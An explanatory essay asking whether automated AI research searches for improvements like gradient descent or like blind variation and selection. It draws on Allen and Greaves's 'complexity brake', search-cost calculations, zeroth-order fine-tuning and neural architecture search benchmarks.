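# Whether AI-driven AI research resembles gradient descent or blind variation and selection

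## The question, and the argument against rapid progress that it bears on

AI-driven AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. A language model that can write and run code proposes a change to how another model learns, runs the experiment, and uses the result to choose what to try next. How fast this research can go depends partly on how it finds improvements. Each result might show which direction to go next, as in gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Or the research might work more like biological evolution, which produces many variants, most of them useless, and keeps the few that do well.

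The difference between gradient descent and blind variation and selection bears on an old dispute about whether runaway AI progress is possible. According to a well-known 2011 argument that it is not, people must understand a mind before they can build one, and this understanding gets harder to gain as it advances. A common and correct reply is that optimisation can build things nobody understands. However, some kinds of optimisation are far less efficient than others.

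### The inner loop and the outer loop

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight w, with one training example whose input is 2 and right answer is 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and w starts at 1, the model outputs 2 and the loss is 16.

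The gradient is a list of numbers that show how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Here the list has one entry, 4(2w − 6), which equals −16 at the start. The minus sign means the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient by some fraction of its size, without trying several values to see which is best. With a fraction of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to the right value, 3.

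Large language models have billions of weights, and a calculation called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight with about as much computation as running the model a few times. Each slope describes the loss only near the current weights, so too large a step can raise the loss. If the fraction had been 0.3, the first step would have increased w to 5.8 and raised the loss to 31.36. Gradient descent also needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change.

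All of this is the inner loop. An outer loop around it changes the recipe for training, which includes the code, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), the data and the settings. Suppose a researcher trains a small language model and measures a loss of 3.20 on text she held back from training. She replaces one mathematical function inside the network with another, trains again from scratch, gets 3.17 and keeps the change. Then she makes the network deeper and narrower, gets 3.24 and undoes that change. Each trial (one proposed change, tested by running it) requires a training run and produces a score.

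No list of slopes comes with that score. A line of code cannot change by a thousandth, so there is nothing to take the slope of. A few parts of the recipe are continuous, such as the fraction in the example above, and for those she could estimate a slope from two runs at neighbouring values, but that buys one slope for the price of an extra run. Taken literally, then, her outer loop is not gradient descent. What remains open is whether past results, together with what the proposer already knows, can supply something that does the same job as a direction. (The proposer is whatever generates the next change to try: a person, a random generator, an algorithm or a language model.)

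### What "blind" means

The literature on the evolutionary picture goes back to a 1960 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". Campbell held that every real gain in knowledge needs a mechanism that produces variations, a consistent process that selects among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected.

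He attached several conditions to the word "blind". Variations should arise independently of the circumstances in which they occur. A correct trial should be no more likely at one point in the series than another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect one. A trial that follows a failure should not count as a correction of it or use the direction of its error. Gradient descent violates the last condition. In the one-weight model, the −16 is the direction of the error, and the next value of w is calculated from it.

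The condition about correct and incorrect trials has caused more trouble, because it sounds as though all variants must be equally likely. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes that he made this mistake himself during decades of defending the theory. Campbell never required randomness, though he never defined blindness precisely either. The philosopher Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, takes a definition from biology. Mutations are far from equally likely, since some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light or certain chemicals raise the rate. Biologists still regard them as undirected, because the chance of a mutation does not depend on whether it would help the organism. In the formal version that Kronfeldner takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, mutation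 from gene variant A to variant a is directed only if it is more probable than the reverse, and more probable *because* a is fitter. Mutation is therefore still undirected if it favours fitter variants only by coincidence.

Kronfeldner describes a scale from zero to 100 per cent for how closely the factors that produce variants are coupled to the factors that select them. Genetic mutation is at zero. The view usually credited to Lamarck is at the top, because it holds that the environment directly induces useful traits and selection plays no role. Gradient descent also belongs near the top, since the error determines how the parameters change.

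Biologists call variation "blind" only when there is no coupling. By 1974, Campbell had broadened the term to mean "unjustified", so that it covered every case short of full coupling in which whoever produces an idea does not know in advance whether it is worthwhile. Simonton follows this later usage and grades blindness by v, the creator's prior knowledge of how useful the variation will be, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise. In his example, James Watson was trying out molecular models of the DNA bases and knew that one of four available pairings had to fit, so v was about 0.25 for each.

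Simonton defines an idea's "sightedness" as p × u × v and its creativity as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the probability that the idea comes up at the start, u is its eventual usefulness, and v is how much the thinker knows about that usefulness in advance. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, which Simonton uses to show that a single variation can be partly guided and partly blind.

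Kronfeldner thinks this sort of reconciliation makes the claim trivial, and that seems right for automated research. Hardly anyone runs an experiment whose outcome they already know, so under the looser meaning nearly all research is blind by definition, which leaves nothing to test. The biologists' meaning is more useful. They call variation blind when a change's chance of being tried does not depend on whether it will help. Under this definition, variation is either blind or steered, though the amount of steering can vary.

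There is a lot of room between random mutation and gradient descent. A mechanic with a dead engine checks likely causes first, such as the battery. She has no formula that computes the repair, and several of her guesses will be wrong, but they are much better than random guesses. This is informed variation, in which knowledge makes discrete changes more likely to help than random ones, but each change still has to be tested. *The Principle of Blind Variation* notes that the expectations that guide practical problem-solving come from earlier trial and error. A language model trained on many machine-learning papers might have such expectations too, even if it learns nothing from its own experiments.

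Knowledge can also enter a search before the search generates any candidates. Campbell discussed Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, which kept only transformations that made a proposition more similar to the target. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) reproduces passages in which he treated this rule as a partial truth that someone had already discovered. The rule shrinks the search but also excludes proofs that must first move away from the target. Campbell insisted that new discoveries within the remaining space still depend on blind generation. So a random generator can look clever if experts have pruned its search space, the set of changes it can make.

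### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, argued against rapid progress in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Kurzweil relied on a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves answered that faster computers only run today's software faster, and that smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

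Allen and Greaves argued that such understanding is subject to a "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, each further step requires more specialised knowledge, and their theories become more elaborate. Their main example was the brain. A computer chip repeats identical transistors by the billion, whereas evolution has refined each neural circuit separately, so closer study keeps revealing more variation. *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post that reprints this passage, extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics. A reader commented that science sometimes reduces complexity, saying that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Allen and Greaves also denied that discoveries come on a regular schedule. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work interrupted by "unpredictable flashes of insight".

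AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in steps and identifies three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Automated AI research is an attempt at the third, and the brake is supposed to slow that route too. AI Impacts points out a weakness that is hard to answer. Allen's article gives no comparable measurements of how fast either field moves, and nobody can work out whether a goal will be reached by a particular date just from knowing that progress is slow and there is far to go.

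Kurzweil's reply mostly disputed how complex the brain is. Quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he argued that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must come from massive repetition. He said much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, but he still expected engineers to need to understand in detail how types of neurons work. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise that people must understand the brain, arguing that they can copy one into a computer if scanners become good enough.

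A better reason to reject the premise, and one that does not depend on brain scanning, is that an optimiser needs a score and a way of making changes but not a theory. Allen and Greaves themselves wrote that millions of years of evolution shaped every structure in the brain. Evolution produced the intricacy they offered as a warning without any understanding of how the brain works. Gradient descent likewise sets billions of weights, and the engineers who run it cannot say what most of them do.

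This is a good answer for the inner loop. But the inner loop runs inside a recipe, and better recipes have to come from the outer loop, where the two examples lead to different conclusions. Gradient descent gets a direction from every error for all the weights at once, so a more complicated system need not take many more steps to improve. If outer-loop research worked like that, the complexity brake would do little to slow it. Evolution also managed without understanding, but it went through a vast number of organisms over an immense stretch of time. A blind outer loop would go through training runs instead, and it would need more of them for each gain as systems grew more intricate and the easy gains ran out. The complexity brake would then still slow progress, by raising the amount of computing power each gain required.

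The argument is difficult to apply to informed variation, which beats chance only as far as the proposer's knowledge allows. Allen and Greaves expected that knowledge to become harder to get. Whether their complexity brake would slow progress here would depend on whether the proposer learns enough from the experiments to keep making good guesses as the problems get harder. The 2011 exchange doesn't settle this, and it seems to be a question for experiments.

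### How to tell the pictures apart

The simplest check is to compare the method with a random baseline, which samples candidates from the same search space, on the same budget, without learning from their scores. If the method does no better than the baseline, learning from scores gave it no advantage, and its results are due to the people who designed the search space or to the number of candidates tried. If it does better, the result is harder to interpret, because blind mutation combined with selection (keeping the variants that score well and building on them) can also beat random sampling. It can do so because each round starts from the variants kept in the last.

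It therefore helps to examine the proposals before selection. The hit rate is the share of trials that yield an improvement worth keeping. If a proposer's hit rate is well above that of random changes to the same starting program, something is guiding its proposals. Sober's "because" still applies, however, since a proposer that always suggests a smaller step size will look well informed on any problem where the step size happens to be too large.

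False feedback can test whether the proposer uses its results to choose what to try next. An experimenter can show the proposer shuffled or wrong scores while still using the true scores to decide which changes to keep, because selecting on false scores would ruin even a blind search. If the proposals get worse, the proposer was using its results to guide them. If they stay as good as before, its guidance comes from what it knew at the outset, and more experiments will not help it choose better changes to propose.

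The measure closest to Allen and Greaves's worry is how the number of trials per improvement grows. A slowdown alone is weak evidence. Even the one-weight model's loss fell by more than 10 points on its first step and less than 4 on its second, because it was getting close to the answer. A better test is to compare how many trials the next improvement takes in simpler systems and in systems with more things to adjust.

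## How the cost of searching grows with the number of things to adjust

Calculations for smooth losses show that the number of trials a blind search needs grows in proportion to the number of adjustable quantities that affect the score. There may be few of these, even when there are many quantities to adjust. The number of adjustable quantities makes almost no difference to gradient descent.

### One random step against one gradient step

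Over a short enough distance, a smooth loss that depends on d adjustable numbers is close to a tilted plane. The gradient gives the direction of steepest descent, and a step in that direction lowers the loss as much as any step of that length can. A step of the same length in a random direction achieves only part of that reduction, depending on how closely it points downhill.

When there are d things to adjust, a random step of length 1 has components along d perpendicular axes, one of which points downhill. The squares of the components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the downhill component is typically about 1/√d in size. When d is large, this component follows a bell curve, so its average size is √(2/π) × 1/√d. Half of all random steps go uphill, and a search that keeps only helpful steps gains nothing from them, so its average downhill progress per step tried is half that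 size, or 1/√(2πd).

It takes about eight random trials to match the gain from one gradient step when there are 10 adjustable numbers, and about 79,000 when there are a billion.

A tilted plane is actually too kind to random search, because the sideways part of a step does no harm there. On a curved loss it does. The standard example is a round bowl, f(x) = |x|², where the loss is the squared distance to the optimum. Take the simplest evolutionary strategy, with one parent and one mutant. It adds a random amount of typical size σ to each of the d numbers and keeps the mutant if the loss falls. If the parent is at distance R, the mutant's squared distance is approximately

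R² − 2Rσz + dσ²

where z is a draw from a bell curve with spread 1 and measures how lucky the mutation was in the direction of the optimum. The last term is the price of moving in all the other directions as well.

Now write σ as sR/d, so that s sets the size of the mutation. The distance shrinks, in natural-log terms, by (sz − s²/2)/d, and the strategy keeps the mutant when z is above s/2. The average gain over kept and discarded mutants is then

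[s·φ(s/2) − (s²/2)·P(z > s/2)] / d

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The best value of s is about 1.224. At that setting 27 per cent of mutants succeed and the average gain is about 0.2025/d per trial, the same constant that Shir (2026), in *The Quantum Sphere*, gives as the maximum for this strategy. Halving the distance means a gain of 0.693, so it takes about 3.4d trials.

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to d rather than √d, because two effects each reduce the progress per mutation by a factor of √d. The strategy's best mutations have a total length of about 1.22R/√d, so they get shorter as d grows, and only about 1/√d of that length is in the right direction.

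The gradient of the same bowl is 2x. If each step of gradient descent subtracts a tenth of the gradient from x, it takes x to 0.8x, and the distance falls below half its starting value on the fourth step, whatever the value of d.

| Adjustable numbers | Average gain of a random step on a plane, as a share of the gradient step's | Mutation trials to halve the distance on the bowl | Gradient steps to do the same |
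|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | about 34 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | about 3,400 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 0.0013% | about 3.4 billion | 4 |

According to Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, computing a whole gradient takes at most four times as much work as computing a score, however large d is.

Gradient descent is slow on a stretched bowl, one that curves much more in some directions than in others. The steepest direction limits how large a step can safely be, so progress along the shallowest direction is slow. The condition number measures this stretch as the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If it is 100 and each step is sized to reach the bottom along the steepest direction, the remaining distance along the shallowest shrinks by 1 per cent a step and takes 69 steps to halve, whether there are two dimensions or a billion.

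### Learning from the failures too

The one-mutant strategy throws away most of what it measures, including mutations that raised the loss a lot and would have been good to make in reverse. A less wasteful method makes a small random change to all the numbers at once, measures how much the score moved, and then steps along that same line, forwards or backwards, in proportion to the measured slope. Optimisation researchers call this a zeroth-order method because it uses scores without their derivatives.

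On average this step points exactly along the gradient, but any single step is mostly noise. Nesterov shows that the step's squared length can average up to n + 4 times that of the true gradient, where n is the number of dimensions, so the method must take much smaller steps to avoid overshooting. He concludes that such methods usually need at most n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods.

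Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied whether a better method could avoid this slowdown in noisy problems where a method can measure two scores at each step. With d things to adjust, their score-only method's error after k steps shrinks like √d/√k, compared with 1/√k for a method that uses the gradient. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² steps with scores alone and 1/ε² with the gradient. They also proved that no method working from such scores can improve on this rate by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

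Learning from failures doesn't remove the factor of d, because comparing two scores gives the slope along only one line, and a gradient consists of d slopes, one for each thing being adjusted.

### Counting bits

Counting information gives the same limit. Trying k candidates and finding out only which was best gives at most log₂ k bits, because there are only k possible answers. Comparing one mutant with its parent therefore gives at most one bit. At a success rate of 27 per cent, it gives about 0.84 bits, because a more predictable result is less informative.

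With d things to adjust, halving the distance to an unknown optimum takes about d bits of information. A ball in d dimensions has 2^d times the volume of a ball half as wide, so finding the right smaller ball means choosing among at least 2^d possibilities. Finding out which of two candidates is better gives at most one bit, so a search that relies only on such comparisons needs about d trials for each halving, even with the best choice of candidates, compared with 3.4d for the blind strategy.

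Mutating blindly therefore multiplies the number of trials by only about three. The search takes many trials mainly because each one provides so little information. The calculation assumes that the searcher starts with no idea where in the ball the optimum lies. Any prior knowledge reduces the number of bits the trials have to supply.

Running many trials at once saves time but wastes information if only the best result is used. Learning which of 1,000 trials did best gives at most 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per trial. A gradient for a billion weights has a billion entries, and their signs alone could carry a billion bits.

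Biologists have argued about a similar limit on evolution. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* describes the simple version of this limit. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which provides 3 bits of information per generation.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay showed that recombination can make a population improve much faster than mutation alone. In his model a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. A population gains on the order of one good position per generation through mutation alone, but on the order of √G with sexual reproduction. Suppose G is a million and half the positions are good. Random mixing of genes makes the number of good positions vary between children with a standard deviation of about 500. The fitter half average about 400 above the mean, and because fitness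 adds up across positions, their children also average roughly 400 above the original mean.

This is consistent with the rule of one bit per yes-or-no decision, because thousands of such decisions occur in each generation of a population of thousands. Without recombination, most of that information is wasted, because useful mutations that arise in different lineages can't combine in the same descendant.

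Simulations reported in an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* seem to support MacKay. A program with sexual reproduction did not reproduce the simple limit. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount of genetic information the population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as it should in MacKay's model. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a much stricter limit that Worden derived in 1995, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. His derivation included sexual reproduction. The limit applies to the information expressed in one part of an organism and depends on how strongly selection acts on that part, so it is hard to compare with MacKay's.

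In *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, Andrews and Salzberg generalise MacKay's models to compare genetic algorithms, which recombine candidates, with hill-climbing by random changes. In AI research, the equivalent of recombination is merging improvements from separate experiments. How much this helps depends on whether the gains add up, as MacKay assumes.

### When most directions do not matter

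The calculations so far treat every adjustable number as equally important. Suppose a bowl has a billion adjustable numbers, but only ten affect the loss. The one-mutant strategy then halves the distance to the minimum along those ten in about 34 trials, rather than 3.4 billion. The number of trials depends on the effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions that affect the loss.

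Shir studies how to shape a laser pulse by setting a phase at each of N pixels. Adding the same amount to every phase changes nothing, and neither does adding a steady ramp, so only N − 2 directions matter. He proves that near the optimum an evolution strategy behaves as it would on a bowl in those N − 2 directions. In simulations with 32 to 160 pixels, the strategy ran at 88 to 96 per cent of the speed given by the formula for a perfectly round bowl.

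Usually directions matter to different degrees, and a plain count won't do. On a stretched bowl, the cost of gradient descent depends on the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For the one-mutant strategy, Shir notes, what matters is the sum of all the curvatures compared with the smallest. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the extra cost of searching blindly:

sum of all curvatures / largest curvature

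The sum of the curvatures divided by the largest curvature equals d, the number of things to adjust, on a round bowl, but it can be much smaller on a very uneven one. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and a million others have 0.0001 each, the curvatures sum to 200 and the ratio is 2.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this ratio the effective rank and use it to explain a result that looked impossible. They fine-tuned language models with up to 66 billion weights using scores alone. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Their method, MeZO, nudges every weight by a small random amount and measures the loss, then nudges every weight the opposite way and measures again. It then moves the weights along that line according to the difference between the two losses. The method could not have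 worked if the slowdown had been anywhere near the number of weights.

On a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO took 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 that ordinary fine-tuning took. It came within 1 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It did clearly worse on some of the others, including CommitmentBank, a test of textual inference, where its best variant scored 69.6 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9.

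MeZO also makes it possible to measure how much information fine-tuning uses. Since a computer can regenerate each random nudge from a seed, a complete record of the fine-tuning needs only the first seed and one two-byte number per step. For the model with 66 billion weights, that comes to less than 0.1 megabytes. Over 20,000 steps, the scores contributed at most about 320,000 bits, or one bit for every 200,000 weights. Since that was enough, fine-tuning on these tasks can't have needed much information.

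MeZO can also optimise accuracy directly, even though accuracy has no useful gradient. Malladi and colleagues tried this on a smaller model. On one sentiment task, the result was almost as good as when MeZO used the loss, but on TREC, a question-classification task, it fell from 94.3 per cent to 68.6. One likely reason is that accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so many small adjustments give no information about which way to move. Outer-loop research often has to work with scores like this.

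Malladi and colleagues assumed a low effective rank for their large models because measuring it would have taken too much computation. They had indirect support, including earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded while adjusting fewer than 200 parameters. The best evidence is probably their own test of whether the number of weights determines how quickly tuning works. If it did, tuning only a small add-on to the network should have been far faster than tuning all of it, but the speeds were not substantially different.

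*Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) builds a guess about the important directions into the search by restricting the random nudges to a low-rank structure like the one real gradients tend to have. The method beat MeZO on five of six tasks at each of two model sizes, 30 billion and 66 billion weights, mostly by small margins. Other strategies, such as CMA-ES, use earlier scores to choose which directions to vary.

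In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round they made 30 randomly altered copies of a model, scored every copy, and moved the model's weights by a score-weighted average of the 30 alterations. Earlier work of this kind used 10,000 or more copies for models with only millions of weights.

Qiu and colleagues tested their evolution method on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target 950, for example, one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Their method scored higher than two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models. It raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5 per cent. It raised the largest model's score from 8.1 to 61.2 per cent, compared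 with 51.3 per cent for reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run.

In a space of 8 billion dimensions, a step that averages 30 random directions is almost at right angles to the true gradient. Only about √(30 / 8 billion), or 0.00006, of its length lies along the gradient. Searching this way can work only if the rest of the step does very little harm, which a low effective dimension would explain.

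Neither method had the exact gradient of what it was trying to improve, so this result doesn't show that evolution beats gradient descent. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but in Countdown it gets a single reward for a whole answer and has to estimate from samples which parts of the answer deserved it. The models had also been pretrained, which uses gradient descent. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues phrased the task with a suitable prompt, and their explanation assumes that earlier training had prepared the model for something close to the new task. So gradient descent may be a large part of why the later search had so few directions to explore.

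### From weights to recipes

A training recipe has far fewer adjustable parts than a model has weights. If it had 50 numerical settings that all mattered equally, and the loss were shaped like a round bowl, blind mutation would halve the distance to the best settings in about 170 trials. If only five settings mattered, it would take about 17, which helps explain why even random search over such settings can work fairly well. Both counts are far below the 3.4 billion trials that the same calculation gives for a model with a billion weights, but each trial of a recipe requires a training run.

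Many changes to a recipe are edits to code, where there is no bowl and no distance to halve, but the information count still applies. Suppose a thousand edits look possible and one of them helps. Random draws take 1,000 trials on average to find it. If the proposer knows enough before any experiment to narrow the list to 20 edits that include the right one, random draws take 20 trials on average. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

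Knowledge helps a search much more when changes work only in combination. If an improvement needs two particular edits together, a thousand candidate edits make about 500,000 pairs to try, while an informed proposer's shortlist of 20 makes 190. The informed proposer's advantage grows from a factor of 50 for single edits to more than 2,600 for pairs.

The strength of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake depends on how the parts of a recipe interact. If a more complicated recipe just has more parts that matter independently, a blind search slows down in proportion to their number, which is a fairly mild brake. If the remaining gains increasingly depend on getting several things right at once, the number of trials needed multiplies with each extra thing, and the search soon becomes hopeless unless the proposer knows where to look.

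## Random search as a rival to automated architecture design

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. Researchers have generated candidate networks using learned guesses, blind mutation, gradients and random sampling, often on nearly the same problems, so the methods can be compared fairly directly. In 2019 several groups found that random sampling did almost as well as the more elaborate methods.

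### Early ways of proposing a network

*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) divides a search into three parts. The search space is a set of networks, a strategy picks networks from it, and a test estimates how good each one is. The simplest test is to train the network and measure its accuracy on data held back from training.

Most searches design only a cell, a small graph of standard operations, and stack copies of it in a skeleton that people have fixed in advance. This still leaves many possible networks. White and colleagues give 10^35 for one popular space, NASNet, and 10^18 for another. They also note that the more decisions people make by hand, the more easily a search finds a good network, but the less likely it is to find a really new one.

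Barret Zoph and Quoc Le drew wide attention to automated architecture design in 2017. They used a neural network to write descriptions of candidate architectures, and reinforcement learning to make the choices that had led to high scores more likely. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, report that finding a language model this way took about 10,000 days of processor time. A follow-up search in the NASNet space took 2,000 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day.

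In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the learned proposer with random mutation. Their method keeps a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate one and usually makes one random change to the copy, such as swapping an operation or rewiring a connection. It trains the copy, adds it to the population and discards the oldest member. One experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about a week.

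ENAS, published in 2018, reduced the compute needed for a search to about half a GPU-day by sharing weights. It trains one large network that contains every candidate architecture. Each candidate takes its weights from that network, so the search can score it without training it separately.

DARTS, from the same year, brought gradient descent into the outer loop. An operation cannot change by a thousandth, but a blend of operations can. Where a cell has to use one of eight operations, DARTS runs all eight and mixes their outputs:

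output = p₁o₁(x) + … + p₈o₈(x), with pᵢ = e^(αᵢ) / (e^(α₁) + … + e^(α₈))

The numbers α are continuous, so backpropagation gives a slope for each, and gradient descent adjusts them alongside the weights. At the end, DARTS keeps only the operation with the largest share at each point. A search took 2 to 5 GPU-days.

### Giving random search the same budget

The ENAS and DARTS papers included only tiny random baselines. The ENAS paper evaluated a single random network, and the DARTS paper evaluated 8 on one benchmark and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar ran random search in the same search spaces with about as much computing power as DARTS used.

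Random search was built in two versions. The first uses early stopping: it trains each random network for one epoch (one pass through the data), gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. Scores determine which networks continue training, but not which networks the search proposes next. The second version shares weights among candidates, as ENAS does. It trains one large network on randomly chosen candidates, then uses it to score thousands more.

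The two benchmarks were Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Penn Treebank score is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better.

| Method | What proposes the networks | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Error, CIFAR-10 | GPU-days (text / images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as retrained by DARTS's developers | Reinforcement learning | 58.6 | 2.91% | not known / 6 |
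| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Gradient descent | 55.9 | 2.78% | 2 / 10 |
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | Chance | 59.4 | 3.29% | 2 / 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | Chance | 56.4 | 3.03% | 2 / 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | Chance | 55.5 | 2.85% | 1.25 / 9.7 |

On text, random search with weight sharing beat every earlier architecture search, though a hand-designed network with an improved output layer had already done better, with a perplexity of 54.4. On images, DARTS kept a small lead. ENAS's own paper gives better figures than the table, with a perplexity of 56.3 on text and an error of 2.89 per cent on images. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the perplexity figure from the published code. They say early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on images, but they base this on the best of ten training runs, which had an error of 2.85 per cent. The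 average error was 3.03 per cent.

The three random rows differ mainly in how long they take to test a network. On Penn Treebank a full test took half a GPU-day, so the DARTS paper's baseline could test only 8 networks. With early stopping, a test took 9 minutes and the search covered more than 300 networks. With shared weights, it took about 12 seconds and each search scored 2,000. Random search's perplexity improved by nearly four points, even though its proposals were no better.

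Li and Talwalkar had to adjust the weight-sharing version's settings to get these results, which also varied between runs. A second run on Penn Treebank, identical except for the random seeds, scored 56.5 instead of 55.5, a larger difference than the gap between DARTS and early stopping. On CIFAR-10, six runs ranged from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent and averaged 2.92.

Most published results could not be checked in this way. Li and Talwalkar found that none of 12 papers introducing new search methods at major conferences since 2018 was exactly reproducible. Six came with both search and evaluation code, but none of those six included its random seeds. Many papers reported only the best network from what was presumably a single search.

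Two other groups reached similar conclusions that year. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* that leading methods chose networks that performed, on average, about as well as networks chosen at random. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) tested eight methods on five datasets against the average random network from each method's own search space, and many of them struggled to beat it significantly.

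This result is harsher than Li and Talwalkar's. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one network and returns it, from random search, which draws many and returns the best. A method that only ties with random search may still have found an unusually good network, but if it ties with the average random network, neither its proposals nor its selection has achieved much.

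### Why chance did so well

If a share q of the networks in a space are good enough, n random draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 draws, the chance of getting a network from the best 1 per cent is 95 per cent, whether the space holds ten thousand networks or 10^18. Random search therefore does nearly as well as a perfect search wherever the best 1 per cent are nearly as good as the very best.

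Random search could rival automated architecture design because experts had already built search spaces in which most architectures performed well. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* found that accuracy varied very little within the usual cell-based space. The network's hand-designed skeleton mattered more than the operations the search chose, and tricks in the final training affected the reported scores more than either.

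Searches get much harder without this help. An earlier search space, einspace, consists of networks built from basic operations. Searches in it consistently beat a standard image network only when they started from good existing designs. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) extends einspace to language models. Starting from scratch, its search matched standard designs on a small Shakespeare dataset but fell short on a harder dataset of stories.

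Another reason random search often matches more structured methods is that performance usually depends on only a few of the settings. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio gave this explanation in their 2012 paper "Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization", which compared random search with grid search, a method that tries every combination of a few chosen values. Suppose a model has two settings and only one of them affects the score. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of that setting, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review, gives the same explanation.

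This same low effective dimension let Malladi and colleagues fine-tune huge models from scores alone, and it helps random search even more. Suppose a recipe has ten settings, and a good result requires each setting that matters to fall in the best fifth of its range. If two settings matter, one random trial in 25 succeeds, but if all ten matter, only about one in 9.8 million does.

Noisy scores also narrowed the gap by making the methods that relied on them less effective. When Li and Talwalkar trained the networks from four DARTS searches, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after 600. Scores from shared weights are noisier still. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the network that scored best with shared weights was actually about the 15th to 19th best. Yu and colleagues found that weight sharing distorted the rankings enough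 to make the search less effective. Noise affects random search only when it picks its winner, but it can also lead a guided search to spend its remaining trials in the wrong part of the space.

### Where guided search wins

Random search does not always come so close. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, trained every network in a space of about 423,000 and published the results, so other researchers can look up a network's score instead of training it. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used these results to measure how far random search falls short. The best of 2,000 random networks had an average test accuracy of 93.66 per cent, compared with 94.18 for a perfect search. The best of 2,000 draws should rank around 200th in the whole space, which leaves better networks to find. The gap of 0.52 points is about twice the standard deviation between searches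 (0.25 points), and a better strategy could gain up to that much.

Real and colleagues directly compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the much larger NASNet space. They gave each method 20,000 networks and the same training code, and repeated every search five times. Both guided methods beat random search. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the two ended at about the same accuracy. Li and Talwalkar object that this random search trained every candidate in full, when early stopping would have let it try many more. That matters for anyone choosing a method, but giving every method the same number of trials is a fairer way to judge how well each one proposes architectures.

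The mutations in this experiment were blind. Real and colleagues describe their method as "random search plus selection", and picking each parent at random, instead of taking the best of 25, would turn it back into a kind of random search. Evolution therefore beat random search by building on good networks, without guidance about which changes to propose. Reinforcement learning used its scores to decide what to propose, but its final results were no better than those from blind changes to good networks.

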